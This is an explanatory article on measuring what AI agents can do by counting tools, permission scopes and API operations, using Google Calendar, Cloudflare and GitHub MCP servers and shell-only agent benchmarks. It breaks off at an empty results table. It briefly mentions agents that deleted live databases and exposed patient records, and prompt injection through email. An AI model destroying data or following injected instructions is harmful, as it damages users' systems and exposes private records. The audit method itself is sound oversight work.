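# Counting tools and permission scopes to measure what an AI agent can do

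## What tools, scopes and action spaces are, and why people count them

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A tool is a named function that the agent can call to read, compute or change something outside the model. For example, an office assistant might use a calendar tool to find out when a meeting is and a mail tool to send a message about it. Without these tools, the model could write the message, but it could not look up the meeting time or send the message.

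The action space of an agent is the set of actions it can take in a given configuration. Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), "Tools define an AI agent's action space." People who deploy, audit or regulate agents care about the size of this space because it limits what can go wrong. Stein points to agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do because they had tools for executing code and modifying databases. Likewise, an attacker who hides instructions in an email that an agent will read (a "prompt injection") can make the agent do only what its tools allow.

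Breadth is the number of different effects that an action space allows. Nobody can list all these effects for a real agent, so as a proxy people usually count the agent's tools, the addresses at which outside services accept its requests, or the permissions its user has granted.

### One request, from the model to the calendar

The office assistant is an existing product that anyone can set up. On 1 May 2026 Google Workspace (2026) opened a public preview of its servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common open standard. Programs called MCP servers use it to offer tools to agents. *How are AI Agents used?*, the AI Security Institute's blog post on Stein's study, compares MCP to a universal plug. A server wraps a calendar, a cryptocurrency wallet or a web browser, and any compatible agent can then use it. Google runs a separate server for each of nine products, and the assistant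 needs two of them, Calendar and Gmail.

Before the assistant can do anything, it needs a credential, which is a token, key or login that proves to a system that a request is allowed. Google's servers use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The developer registers the assistant with Google and declares which permissions it will request. The user signs in and approves the request on a consent screen, and Google issues an access token.

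A permission scope is a label on a credential that specifies which operations the credential allows. The service provider defines the scopes. Google writes each one as a string naming the app, the kind of data and the level of access. The setup instructions list three scopes for Calendar, which cover viewing the user's list of calendars, free and busy times, and events. They list two for Gmail, one for reading and one for composing.

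Now the user asks, "When is my next meeting with Ariel?"

1. The client (the program that connects the model to the servers) has already sent each server a `tools/list` request. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the server answers with a definition of every tool: a unique name, a description, and a schema of the inputs the tool expects. The client passes these definitions to the model.
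2. The model picks `list_events` and writes a structured call, which consists of the tool's name and some arguments, such as a range of dates. So far this is only text.
3. The client sends the call to the Calendar server as a `tools/call` request and attaches the access token. The token goes along with every request, not just the one at login.
4. The server checks the token. Under the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, an expired or invalid token gets a refusal. A valid token with too few scopes gets a different one, marked "insufficient_scope", along with the scopes that the request would need, and the client can go back to the user and ask for them.
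5. If the token suffices, the server carries out the operation in Google Calendar. An operation is one thing that a program can ask an outside system to do. In technical terms it is an API endpoint (an address at which a service accepts requests from programs) together with a method, such as read, create or delete. Reading an event and deleting it may use the same address, and they are still two operations.
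6. The result goes back to the model, which answers the user or makes another call.

Mail works the same way, except that the tool in Google's example, `create_draft`, only puts a message in the drafts folder for the user to review and send. An assistant needs another tool to send mail by itself.

A single request therefore involves a tool on the agent's side, an operation on the calendar's side and a scope in between. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be different. Here they are the model, the office worker, the client and Google. The agent's abilities depend on the tool and the token together. To delete an event, it needs both a tool that can express the request,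 such as `delete_event`, and a token that permits deletion rather than only viewing.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server running on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from that machine's settings. There may then be no consent screen listing the scopes, so anyone who wants to know them has to find the credential and look them up.

Suppose the client gives the model only two tools, `list_events` and `create_draft`. The assistant then has a tool count of two and a scope count of five, and both counts are correct.

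### Breadth is not skill, autonomy or severity

If a developer replaces the assistant's model with a better one and leaves everything else alone, the assistant will read calendars more reliably and write better mail, but its breadth stays where it was. Stein keeps this apart under the name of goal complexity, the ability to break a high-level objective into steps and pursue it over a long time. It depends on how much text the model can take in at once, on the memory system around it and on the model itself. His contrast is between customer service agents on an older model such as GPT-4, which handle simple requests one at a time, and a research agent on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which makes steady progress through a long project. A weak model with access to a command line has an enormous action space and will make a mess of most of it. (This also means that a model upgrade can bring long-available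 actions within practical reach without moving any count at all.)

Autonomy is how long the agent acts without a person. Stein attributes it to how someone configures the system, not to the tools. Alexa and Siri require the user's input at most steps. A user can set up Claude Code, a coding agent, to take many actions from one prompt, and it has a mode that skips the permission questions. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but the tool is in the list whether or not a person can deny the call.

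Two versions of the office assistant show why the distinction matters. One has only `create_draft`, so the user must open Gmail and press Send. The other has a tool for sending, and the client shows a confirmation box before each use. The two feel nearly identical to the user, who has to click before the mail goes out in either case. But sending is outside the first version's action space and inside the second's, and changing one setting would let the second version send mail without the click.

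Some confirmation checks fall between a limit on the action space and a preference in the client. When a company's administrator lets a program act for its users across the whole organisation, Google's servers return a confirmation prompt on sensitive calls. The agent's developer did not add that check and may not be able to remove it, so it looks more like a limit on the action space. Still, it seems best to record the check separately and leave the measured breadth unchanged, because the operation is available to anyone who confirms.

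Severity is how much damage one action can do. The tools listed in *Google Calendar MCP server*, from the automation software company Workato, include `get_availability`, which checks for open time, and `delete_event`, which removes or cancels a meeting. Each adds one to a tool count, which is a reasonable way to measure breadth but not risk.

Stein defines the action space more broadly, to include the stakes of the tasks a tool supports and even how widely people use it around the world. A tool for trading cryptocurrency therefore enlarges the action space more than a tool for submitting feedback. This may suit a regulator who wants a single picture of exposure, but when the measure rises, nobody can tell from it whether agents gained more actions or higher-stakes ones. Reporting breadth and severity separately makes it easier to choose a response, because an assistant that gains ten ways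 to read a calendar needs a different response from one that gains a single way to empty a bank account.

### Why counting became the default

People count tools and scopes mainly because the lists already exist. A client has to get an MCP server's list of tools before it can use the server, and the names in that list should be unique within the server, so the tool count is the length of the list. A long list may arrive in several pages, and whoever is counting has to fetch all of them. The consent screen similarly lists the scopes. Counting requires access to the configuration, but nobody has to run the agent, watch it or get any other help from the developer.

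Counting also requires no judgement about what a tool is for. To sort tools into harmless and dangerous ones, somebody has to read descriptions written by the server's author and decide. The MCP specification allows a server to attach annotations about how a tool behaves, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. A server's author can describe a deletion tool as a tidy-up helper, but this doesn't change the count.

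Two people should therefore arrive at the same figure, which is rare in the assessment of AI systems, provided they agree beforehand on which access token to use and how to count repeated scopes. In the revision of the specification dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) permits a server to return only the tools that the caller's scopes allow, so two auditors with different tokens can get different lists from the same server. Google's setup instructions for all nine products contain 35 lines of scopes but only 29 distinct scopes, because two Drive scopes appear again under Docs, Sheets and Slides. A sentence in the method can settle whether to count the repeats, but it couldn't settle a disagreement about how "powerful" the assistant is.

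All of these are reasons of convenience. There is one argument that a count really does track breadth, and it goes as follows. Write *T* for an agent's set of tools and *A*(*T*) for the set of actions those tools make possible, with the credentials and everything else held fixed. If a developer adds tools and removes none, the new set *T′* contains *T*, and then

*A*(*T*) ⊆ *A*(*T′*).

Adding a tool never removes an action, because the agent still has the old tools and can ignore the new one. So if an agent goes from ten tools to fifteen by addition alone, its breadth grows or stays the same. Likewise, granting another scope takes no permission away. A longer tool list might confuse the model and make it choose badly, but that would reduce its skill and leave the same actions possible.

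This property is real but weaker than people tend to assume. The two sides of the formula can be equal. For example, a second tool that searches the same calendar raises the tool count without adding an action, and a narrow scope adds nothing to a token that already holds a broader scope implying it. More importantly, the argument covers only cases in which one list contains the other. It justifies comparing this month's assistant with last month's if the developer has only added tools, but not comparing one company's assistant that has 40 tools with another company's that has six different ones. Most of the comparisons people want to make are of the second kind.

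### Where the numbers turn up

The field's headline figure is a tool count from the AI Security Institute, which reported that publicly released MCP tools rose from around 5,000 to 177,000 in a year. Surapani and colleagues cite the exact total in the opening paragraphs of their review as evidence that the tool layer is growing, which it supports. But the figure counts the tools developers have published, and no agent has all of them at once, so the increase does not mean that the typical agent's action space grew thirty-five-fold.

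Sellers and developers use counts as a sign of completeness. A directory entry titled *Google Workspace*, for an MCP server that covers Google's office products, calls it "the single most complete MCP server" and begins its feature list with "12 services", including Gmail, Drive, Tasks and Search. The entry counts services rather than tools, and a service can be nearly any size. All of Gmail counts as one service, and so does a to-do list. One can't tell from the counts alone whether Google's own nine servers let an agent do less than these twelve services, because that depends on the tools inside each.

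The EU's AI Act makes access to tools a consideration in assessing AI models, but it does not require counting the tools. Under the Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk, which places additional obligations on its provider. Annex XIII lists the criteria that the Commission must take into account. In the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, point (e) concerns benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, and its considerations include the model's level of autonomy and scalability and "the tools it has access to". The same words appear in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the passage of the Act that explains the purpose of the designation. The amending regulation adopted in July 2026 did not change Annex XIII.

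In its published answers to questions about agents, the European Commission states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. But point (e) does not call for a count of tools, and it sets no unit or threshold for them. Other parts of the same annex do use numbers. They refer to the number of parameters, the amount of computation used in training and the number of registered users, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 business users in the Union. An official who has to compare two models under point (e) is left with two lists of tools, and the obvious measure is the length of each list.

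The criterion also applies to a model, while tools belong to an agent, and a count would hide this difference. The same model can sit behind the office assistant with its two tools and behind a coding agent that can run any program, so somebody has to decide whether to look at the tools the provider ships or those customers connect afterwards. Point (e) contains no rule for this, although Recital 111 states that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer once it is on the market or deployers start working with it.

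The treatment of computing power in the same recital is a useful precedent. The legislators call training computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and set a threshold on it, but add that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks and other indicators should supplement it. This is a reasonable way to treat a number that is easy to get but only loosely tied to capability. Tool counts deserve about the same treatment, with particular attention to two ways in which they fail.

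### One tool can replace hundreds, and one scope can outweigh another

Stein mentions three ways ChatGPT could access a user's Google Drive: a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code execution tool with the right access tokens. Each adds one to the tool count, but the browser and code execution tools give access to much more than Drive because they are general-purpose. Their input is free navigation or a program, rather than a form with a few fields.

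Tool counts can mislead badly, as the office assistant shows. Suppose its two tools, `list_events` and `create_draft`, are replaced with a browser in which the user has already signed in to Google. The assistant can still read the calendar and write drafts, and it can now also send and delete mail, share the calendar with strangers and visit every other website where the user is logged in. Yet its tool count falls from two to one, so anyone who measured its action space by that count would record that it had halved.

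Counting scopes fails in a similar way, even though providers define scopes to express limits. In Google's *CalendarScopes*, a reference page for programmers, one scope lets a program "See, edit, share, and permanently delete all the calendars" that the user can access. Another lets it view the user's calendar settings. Each adds one to the count. If the developer of the office assistant replaces the three viewing scopes with the first of these, the scope count for Calendar drops from three to one, but the assistant can now delete whole calendars, when before it could only view events.

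The difference between a broad scope and a narrow one doesn't show in ordinary use either. *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards*, by Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, lists the scopes each task needs. The task of monitoring new events works with either the full `calendar` scope or `calendar.readonly`. Each counts as one scope and provides the same notifications, but a token with the full scope can also delete every calendar in the account.

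## Choosing the unit: what counts as one tool

Counting an agent's tools requires deciding what counts as one tool, and that choice can change the count. Cloudflare, a company that runs and protects websites for other businesses, has an API, a set of requests that programs can send to control its products. In *Code Mode*, Matt Carey searches that API for operations on a website's firewall rules and gets ten. They use only eight addresses, because two accept two methods each. For example, a GET request to `/zones/{zone_id}/rulesets` lists a website's sets of rules, and a POST request to the same address creates a new set.

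Suppose an agent can perform these ten operations and no others. Its breadth then comes out as follows.

| Unit | What it counts here | Number |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server | Cloudflare's server | 1 |
| Tool | `search` and `execute`, the two tools Carey describes | 2 |
| Endpoint | different addresses | 8 |
| Endpoint with method | different operations | 10 |
| Tool with a mode parameter | a reading tool with four modes and a writing tool with six | 2 tools, 10 modes |

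The last row is a hypothetical way to package the same access. A mode parameter is an input that selects which action a tool performs from a fixed list.

The server is the weakest of these units because a server can contain any number of tools. The endpoint is better, but listing the rules and creating a new one share an endpoint and so count as one. The number of tools depends on how a developer packaged the access. The most stable unit is the operation, meaning an endpoint together with its method, because the service provider sets it and repackaging the tools doesn't change it.

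The one exception is an API that uses GraphQL, a query language. Carey mentions that the server also supports one. GraphQL services typically accept every request at a single address with a single method, and the text of the request determines what happens, so it makes more sense to count each named query or change as an operation.

### How Cloudflare put 2,594 tools into two

Cloudflare began with a separate MCP server for each product, each with a fixed set of tools that matched API operations. Carey writes that this worked while the set was small, but that hand-maintained servers could not keep up with an API of over 2,500 endpoints. The company's 2026 server covers the whole API with two tools.

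The reason was to save space in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A model normally reads the definition of every tool before it starts work. Developers measure this text in tokens, which here are fragments of words, not access tokens. According to a table in Cloudflare's documentation, offering the API as 2,594 separate tools would take about 1.17 million tokens, which is more than most models can hold. Describing only the required inputs of each tool would reduce this to about 244,000. The two tools take about 1,000 tokens, however large the API becomes.

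Each tool has a single input, `code`, where the model writes a short JavaScript program. In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from a flood of hostile traffic.

1. The user has already connected the agent to Cloudflare and selected the permissions to grant it. Cloudflare narrows the access token to those permissions.
2. The model calls `search`. The server holds a machine-readable description of the API, with every address, method and input. The model's program loops through the addresses, keeps those that concern firewalls or rulesets, and returns the ten operations. The rest of the description never enters the context window.
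3. The model calls `search` again to look inside one of these operations and find the name of the setting for this kind of attack.
4. The model calls `execute` with a program that sends a request to the API, naming a method and an address. The response lists the rulesets that the website already has.
5. The model calls `execute` once more, and this time the program sends two requests, which fetch the details of two rulesets.

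These four tool calls resulted in three API requests, which used two different operations, both read-only. A log of the tool calls without the code inside them would show `search` twice and `execute` twice, even if the last program had deleted the firewall rules.

The server runs these programs in a sandbox with no file system and, by default, no direct network access. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns*, the program receives a function for sending requests but never the credential. So although `execute` accepts any JavaScript, the code can affect the outside world only through Cloudflare's API. This makes `execute` much narrower than a shell, which can run any command on a computer.

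Permissions set the real limit, as they do for the office assistant. An agent that may only read domain name records has the same two tools as an agent with every permission, and both can find the operation for changing a firewall rule, but the API refuses the first agent's request. The figure of 2,594 is therefore an upper limit on what an agent can do. Cloudflare tells developers in its guide that running code "does not replace authorization" and that they should enforce permissions before a request takes effect.

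Cloudflare has since added a third tool, `docs`, which searches its developer documentation. This raised the tool count by half but gave the agent no new way to change anything in a customer's account. (Cloudflare's table still lists two tools.) Carey notes that when Cloudflare launches a product, the existing tools can find and call the new operations without any new definitions. If the token's permissions extend to the product, the agent's breadth grows while its tool list stays the same.

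2,594 is probably the number of operations rather than addresses, since an address that accepts both GET and POST would normally need a tool for each. An auditor with access to the server can check by removing the filter from Carey's search program. The program already loops through every address and method, so it would then return the whole list.

### GitHub merged its tools and then split some of them

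Cloudflare's case is extreme, but tool counts can also mislead for servers with ordinary tools. The number of tools on the server from GitHub, a code-hosting service, has changed a great deal, while the access behind them has hardly changed.

The server lets agents work with issues (tasks and bug reports) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). In mid-October, GitHub (2025) merged six tools for reading pull requests into one, `pull_request_read`. The new tool has a `method` parameter with six values, one for each old tool. Two weeks later, GitHub (2025) did the same to another 13 tools.

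| New tool | Old tools it replaced | Values of `method` |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request_review_write` | 4 | 3 |
| `issue_read` | 4 | 4 |
| `issue_write` | 2 | 2 |
| `sub_issue_write` | 3 | 3 |
| Total: 4 | 13 | 12 |

The tool count for this group fell by 69%, but the agent could still do the same things. Counting each method instead gives a much steadier result, although it is off by one. The old server had one tool that created and submitted a review and another that created a review and left it pending, and both appear to have become `create`.

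GitHub sometimes needs the finer unit. That December, GitHub (2025) introduced a "lockdown mode" that keeps text by untrusted outsiders away from an agent working in a public repository. The mode treats methods of the same tool differently. For an issue that an outsider wrote, `issue_read:get` returns an error, while `issue_read:get_comments` leaves out outsiders' comments and returns the rest.

In January, GitHub (2026) consolidated its project-management tools into three, which saved about 23,000 tokens, or half of what the tool list had used. One of the three, `projects_write`, has a `method` parameter that the documentation for version 1.4.0 of the server, published in June, describes only as "The method to execute" (GitHub, 2026). The notes on the other parameters mention six methods, including creating a project and deleting an item from one. Anyone counting methods from the documentation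 has to piece the list together from these notes, so the input schema that the server sends to clients is a better source.

Merging tools makes it harder for users to restrict an agent. In April, mattdholloway (2026) pointed out in *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets*, a proposed change to the server's code, that a user had to enable all of `issue_write` or none of it. The proposal added 20 single-purpose tools. Nineteen of them take over parts of four existing tools, and the proposal marks the other, which switches a pull request in or out of draft, as new. All 20 require the same scope as the tools they came from.

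The proposal split issue updating, previously one method of one tool, into seven tools that change the title, body, state, labels, assignees, milestone and type. An agent with all seven can make the same edits as before. But a user can also give an agent `update_issue_labels` alone, which wasn't possible with the merged tool. Splitting therefore increases the number of available tools and makes it easier to build a narrower agent.

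The split slightly reduced what an agent could do in one call. According to an automated code review, the new `create_issue` accepted only a title and a body, while the merged tool also accepts labels and assignees. An agent could still add those afterwards with the other tools, so it could get about the same results with more calls.

The developers put the new tools behind a feature flag, a setting that turns them on or off, so two copies of the same version can list different tools. GitHub later gave `update_issue_labels` a `method` parameter for adding, removing or replacing labels, so one of the split tools now has several modes again.

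### Registered, shown, callable and called

Even with the unit settled, an agent can have several tool counts. A tool is registered if the agent's configuration includes it, and shown if its definition is in the model's context window. It is callable if a call to it would succeed with the agent's current credentials, and called if the agent has used it. For the two-tool office assistant, all four counts might be two, but they differ once the software loads tools on demand.

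*Tool search tool*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, gives an example in which a developer registers one tool for the weather, one for searching files, and one for searching for other tools. The developer marks the first two as deferred, so the model sees only the search tool at the start. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model searches for "weather", the platform adds the definition of `get_weather` to the conversation, and the model calls it. At the end, three tools are registered, and the model has seen and called two of them. It never saw the file tool, but it could have found and used it at any point.

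The gap is much wider in a realistic set-up. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes an agent connected to five servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take about 55,000 tokens. With a search tool added and the other tools deferred, the agent has 59 registered tools but starts with only the search tool loaded. Each search loads three to five more. Someone who read only the start of a transcript would conclude that the agent had one tool. This arrangement is common, since Anthropic turns tool search on by default in its software for building agents.

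Deferred tools belong in the action space because the model can load them on its own. A tool that the developer never registered doesn't belong there, even if the server offers it to other agents.

Whether an agent can call a tool depends on its credential, and the tool list given to the model may not reflect this. If a user connects to GitHub's server with a "classic" access token, the server hides every tool that the token's scopes don't allow. With the newer "fine-grained" token, the server lists all its tools, and the API refuses requests that the token doesn't permit. Two developers can therefore grant the same permissions and get tool lists of different lengths. If the user connects through OAuth, the server can request a missing scope, so one click may make a tool callable.

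The number of tools called is the easiest count to misread, because it comes from logs and so seems to be hard evidence. It describes what the agent happened to do on the tasks it got, and it also depends on where the log is kept. In an example from Anthropic, an agent looks up the expenses of 20 employees to find out who went over their travel budget. If the model calls the tools one by one, the log shows 20 calls to the expenses tool. If the model instead writes a program that makes the same 20 calls, the model itself makes only one call, to the tool that runs code. The platform labels the calls made inside the program, so an auditor who knows about the label can recover them.

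### Why a shorter list need not mean a narrower agent

Developers have good reasons to shorten tool lists even when they aren't trying to limit agents. GitHub says a full context window raises costs, slows responses and makes the model perform worse. It found that loading three to ten of the most used tools, instead of the default set, cut context window use by roughly 60–90%.

Developers also have more reason to cut some tools than others. In Anthropic's five-server example, the 11 tools for Slack, a workplace chat service, take about 21,000 tokens (roughly 1,900 each), while the 35 tools for GitHub take about 26,000 (roughly 740 each). A developer who wants to save space would start with the tools that have the longest definitions, which may not be the most powerful ones.

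The meaning of a fall in the tool count depends on where the operations went. After a merger like GitHub's, they are inside the remaining tools. Sometimes the agent needs an extra step to reach them. Agarwal and Peet, in *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools*, describe cutting a coding assistant's default tools from 40 to 13 and gathering similar tools into groups called virtual tools. GitHub says the assistant can access hundreds of tools, so 13 is a poor guide to what it can do.

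A smaller default list can limit an agent without removing any tools from the server. Sourcegraph's *Curated default MCP tools* announces that the standard address of the company's code-search server now offers eight tools, while another address still offers the full set. An agent connected to the standard address can now do less, provided that it can't change its own configuration. But a person can restore the full set by editing one line, and an agent that already used the other address lost nothing. GitHub made a similar change in October 2025, when it reduced its default to the five most used groups of tools and kept the others available through the settings.

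Some cuts to a tool list are meant to limit what the agent can do. GitHub's server has a read-only mode that leaves out every tool that writes, even if the user has asked for one by name. Both this mode and merging tools shorten the list, so you can distinguish them only by comparing the operations available before and after the change.

### A procedure for counting

The following steps give a count that survives repackaging. They stop short of working out what the agent's credentials allow, which needs separate treatment.

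1. List every registered tool, including deferred ones. Take the list from the configuration and the servers rather than from a transcript. Count different names, because a tool can appear twice. GitHub's documentation lists `get_label` under both issues and labels, for example.
2. For each parameter, ask what happens when its value changes. If only the data changes, as with the title of an issue, ignore the parameter. If it selects an operation from a fixed list, as `method` does, count one operation for each value.
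3. If a free parameter selects the operation, as `code` does in `execute`, treat the tool as a wrapper and find out what it can reach. Cloudflare's guide describes a second kind of wrapper, a single `code` tool around an existing server. Its description contains definitions of all the tools inside, so it can be expanded by reading it. For `execute`, the list is in the API's description. A tool that runs any command has no such list, so record it as open-ended rather than inventing a number.
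4. Match the results to the provider's operations where possible, and count each operation once. GitHub's seven tools for editing an issue then count as one update. Note any setting that changes the effect a lot without changing the operation. The tool `create_gist`, which saves a piece of text on GitHub, has a setting for whether the text is public.
5. Keep the operations from fixed parameters apart from those behind free ones. The first number comes from the tool definitions and is fairly exact. The second is a ceiling that can rise whenever the provider extends its API.
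6. Record the date, the version of each server, the groups of tools enabled, any feature flags or read-only mode, and the type of credential.

An agent with GitHub's four merged tools from the table above and Cloudflare's current three has a tool count of seven. The GitHub tools contribute 12 operations. Cloudflare's `docs` and `search` contribute one each, since both only look things up. The `code` parameter of `search` accepts free-form input, but it changes only which part of the API's description comes back. The entry in the record would be: "14 fixed operations, plus one wrapper that reaches up to 2,594 Cloudflare operations, before permissions", followed by the configuration and the date.

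## Finding tools that can do the work of many others

A tool that runs any command has no fixed list of operations to count, and it can make most of an agent's other tools redundant. An agent with a shell and ten tools for handling files can do little more than an agent with only the shell. Comparing two tool lists therefore requires finding the general-purpose tools in each and working out what they can replace.

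An agent with a shell can delete a file by running `rm report.txt`, so it doesn't need a separate tool for deleting files. A code interpreter runs programs, usually in Python. Since a Python program can open files, contact websites and start other programs, a code interpreter can often do whatever a shell can. A shell can also run Python.

A browser, as in the office assistant example, replaces the dedicated tool for any service whose website the user is logged in to. A database query tool accepts statements in a language such as SQL, and a line or two can do the work of each dedicated tool such as `get_customer`, `count_orders` or `delete_invoice`. A generic web-request tool, which accepts an address, a method and some content, can send nearly any request that a web service's dedicated tool would, if the agent can attach the right credential.

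The quickest way to find such tools is to look for parameters called `command`, `code`, `query` or `url`. The name isn't proof, because a search tool's `query` is usually just a phrase to look up. A browser can also be split across many tools. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave their browser agents a server with 21 tools for tasks such as taking screenshots, filling in forms and managing tabs. Most of these do little alone, but together they can operate most websites, so it makes sense to look at groups of tools as well as single ones.

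### One shell and ten file tools

One tool covers another if, in the same environment, it can produce every effect that the other can. Write *E*(*t*) for the set of effects that a tool *t* can produce in a given environment. Then *t* covers *u* when

*E*(*u*) ⊆ *E*(*t*).

The ten file tools below come from two tool catalogues that *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used to compare agents with and without a shell. The middle column lists commands that do the same job.

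| File tool | In a shell | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| `list_files` | `ls` | yes |
| `get_directory_tree` | `find` | yes |
| `get_file_metadata` | `stat` | yes |
| `search_files` | `find` or `grep` | yes |
| `read_text_file` | `cat` | yes |
| `write_file` | `printf` or `tee` | yes |
| `write_docx` | `pandoc` or a Python script | if the software is installed |
| `write_xlsx` | a Python script | if the software is installed |
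| `write_pptx` | `pandoc` or a Python script | if the software is installed |
| `read_image_file` | `tesseract`, which extracts text from images | only partly |

The last row is an exception because a shell normally returns text. The agent could extract the words from a scanned invoice, but it couldn't look at a photograph. If the computer has the software for office documents, the shell covers nine of the ten tools, and dropping every covered tool takes the list from eleven to two. (When two tools cover each other, as a shell and a code interpreter often do, one of them has to stay on the list.)

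The reverse doesn't hold. An agent with only the ten file tools could save a program with `write_file`, but none of its tools would run it. This depends on the environment, though, because some computers automatically run whatever is in a certain folder.

To show that a general-purpose tool covers a narrow one, an evaluator has to find, for each thing the narrow tool can do, an input to the general-purpose tool that does the same. If even one of those things has no such input, the general-purpose tool does not cover the narrow one. Coverage is transitive. If a shell can start and control a browser, and the browser covers a webmail tool, then the shell covers the webmail tool too.

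The phrase "in the same environment" matters because an agent's tools may run in different places. Google's calendar tools run on Google's servers and act with the user's access token. A shell on a laptop without that token doesn't cover `list_events`, even though it could send the same request.

Coding agents show the same overlap in use. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compares three bug-fixing agents. One of them, MASAI, has many specialised tools, including a `list` tool that replaces `ls`, and uses its shell almost only to run Python files. OpenHands has fewer tools and uses the shell more often, whichever model it runs on. Despite their different tool lists, all three mostly view files, edit files and run commands.

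### Two moves and a deck of cards

Coverage compares tools one at a time, but tools can do things together that none of them can do alone. This is easy to calculate with a deck of cards.

Suppose an agent has two tools for a deck of 52 cards. One swaps the top two cards, and the other moves the top card to the bottom. With only the swap, the agent can put the deck in two different orders. With only the other move, it can reach 52. With both, it can reach every possible order, and there are

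52! = 52 × 51 × … × 1 ≈ 8 × 10⁶⁷

of them. To see why, suppose the agent wants to exchange the seventh and eighth cards and leave the rest alone. It moves the top card to the bottom six times, which brings those two cards to the top. It swaps them, then moves the top card to the bottom another 46 times. The deck has now gone all the way round, and only the two cards have changed places. The agent can exchange any two neighbours like this, and exchanging neighbours is enough to sort a deck into any order. It never takes more than 1,326 exchanges.

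Suppose another agent has ten light switches and ten tools, each of which flips one switch. Every switch is on or off, so the agent can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Removing any one tool would halve that number. To reach more states than the deck has orders, the agent would need 226 switches and a tool for each.

The two card moves can reach so many outcomes because each move acts on the result of the one before. The switch tools never affect one another, so each only doubles the total. Shell commands are more like the card moves, since one command can use another's output or a file that an earlier command left. In one of the two benchmarks that Mak and colleagues used, 94% of the shell calls contained a loop, a pipe (which feeds one command's output into the next) or something else that combines or scripts commands.

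Counting the possible commands gives only a loose upper limit on the number of different things a shell can do. There are 95 printable ASCII characters, including the space, so there are 95²⁰ ≈ 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible commands of 20 characters. From a given starting point, commands of that length can't have more different results than this, and they have far fewer because nearly all of the strings are gibberish that only produces an error. Many others are the same command with the spaces in different places, and some print a message and change nothing.

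The figure also depends on an arbitrary length limit. Raising the limit to 40 characters increases the figure to about 1.3 × 10⁷⁹, although the computer is the same. An email tool with a 20-character subject line also accepts 3.6 × 10³⁹ different inputs, and each one produces a draft.

A measure of what an agent can do should reflect the states it can reach, meaning the conditions in which it could leave the files, accounts and services around it. Nobody can count the states of a real computer as one can for a deck of cards, and anyone who tried would first have to decide which differences are important. For example, two drafts with different subject lines are different states, but most auditors would call them the same effect. Coverage lets an auditor compare two tools without counting states, by checking only whether one tool can reach everything that the other can.

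### Agents with a shell and nothing else

If a shell covers a long list of tools, an agent with only a shell should do about as well as an agent with the list. Developers have been moving in this direction for some years. In 2024, CodeAct treated an agent's actions as executable code, as Bechard and colleagues note in their history of the idea. A later coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, has only one tool, the widely used shell Bash, according to its page on PyPI, a catalogue of Python software.

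SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems reported on GitHub, uses mini-SWE-agent for its "Bash Only" leaderboard. The leaderboard's description of this set-up includes "No tools", while Vals AI, which tests models with a similar set-up, calls it "a single tool". So an agent with only a shell can be counted as having zero tools or one. These tests give every model the same shell in order to compare the models, so they can't show whether a longer tool list would have helped, which would take an experiment with the same model and different tools.

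Mak and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran one with two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their first benchmark, TheAgentCompany, has 174 tasks set in a simulated software company with four online services and 17 coworkers. The researchers wrote 60 tools for it. The second, APEX-Agents, has 20 tools and 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The table gives average scores, which include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

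| What the agent had | TheAgentCompany: Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany: GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents: Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tools only (60 or 20) | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Shell and listed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell only | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Programs that can use only the listed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |

The agent with 61 tools on TheAgentCompany is the most informative because it can be compared with both the shell alone and the other 60 tools alone. Adding the shell to the 60 tools raised the score by 24.1 points, while adding the 60 tools to the shell changed it by −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +1.9). These results are consistent with the shell covering nearly everything the tasks required from the 60 tools. The shell also saved money, using between 19% and 72% fewer tokens than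 the listed tools alone.

The agents in the bottom row of the table could write programs with loops and conditions, but those programs could act only through the listed tools. These agents performed much more like the agents that called the tools one by one than like the shell-only agents, which suggests that the gain comes more from the shell's wider reach than from the ability to write programs. Part of the difference may be familiarity, since models get a lot of practice with Bash in training and probably less with this restricted kind of program. On TheAgentCompany, 65% of the restricted agents' calls succeeded, against 92% for the shell-only agents.

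In another version of the experiment, the researchers encouraged the agents to save useful scripts and reuse them. Agents used one such script, written for the file-storage service ownCloud, in 122 runs, and its nearest equivalent among the listed tools is a family of 15 tools. Other scripts, such as one that reads text from scanned PDFs, had no direct equivalent on the list. An agent with a shell can therefore build its own narrow tools while its registered tool count stays at one.

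The researchers wrote the 60 tools themselves, so a better list might have scored higher. Bechard and colleagues, at the software company ServiceNow, avoided this problem by using public MCP servers as they found them. They tested four models on three business platforms. These are the success rates for GPT-5.4:

| Platform | Number of MCP tools | Agent with MCP tools | Agent with a browser | Agent with a terminal |
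|---|---|---|---|---|
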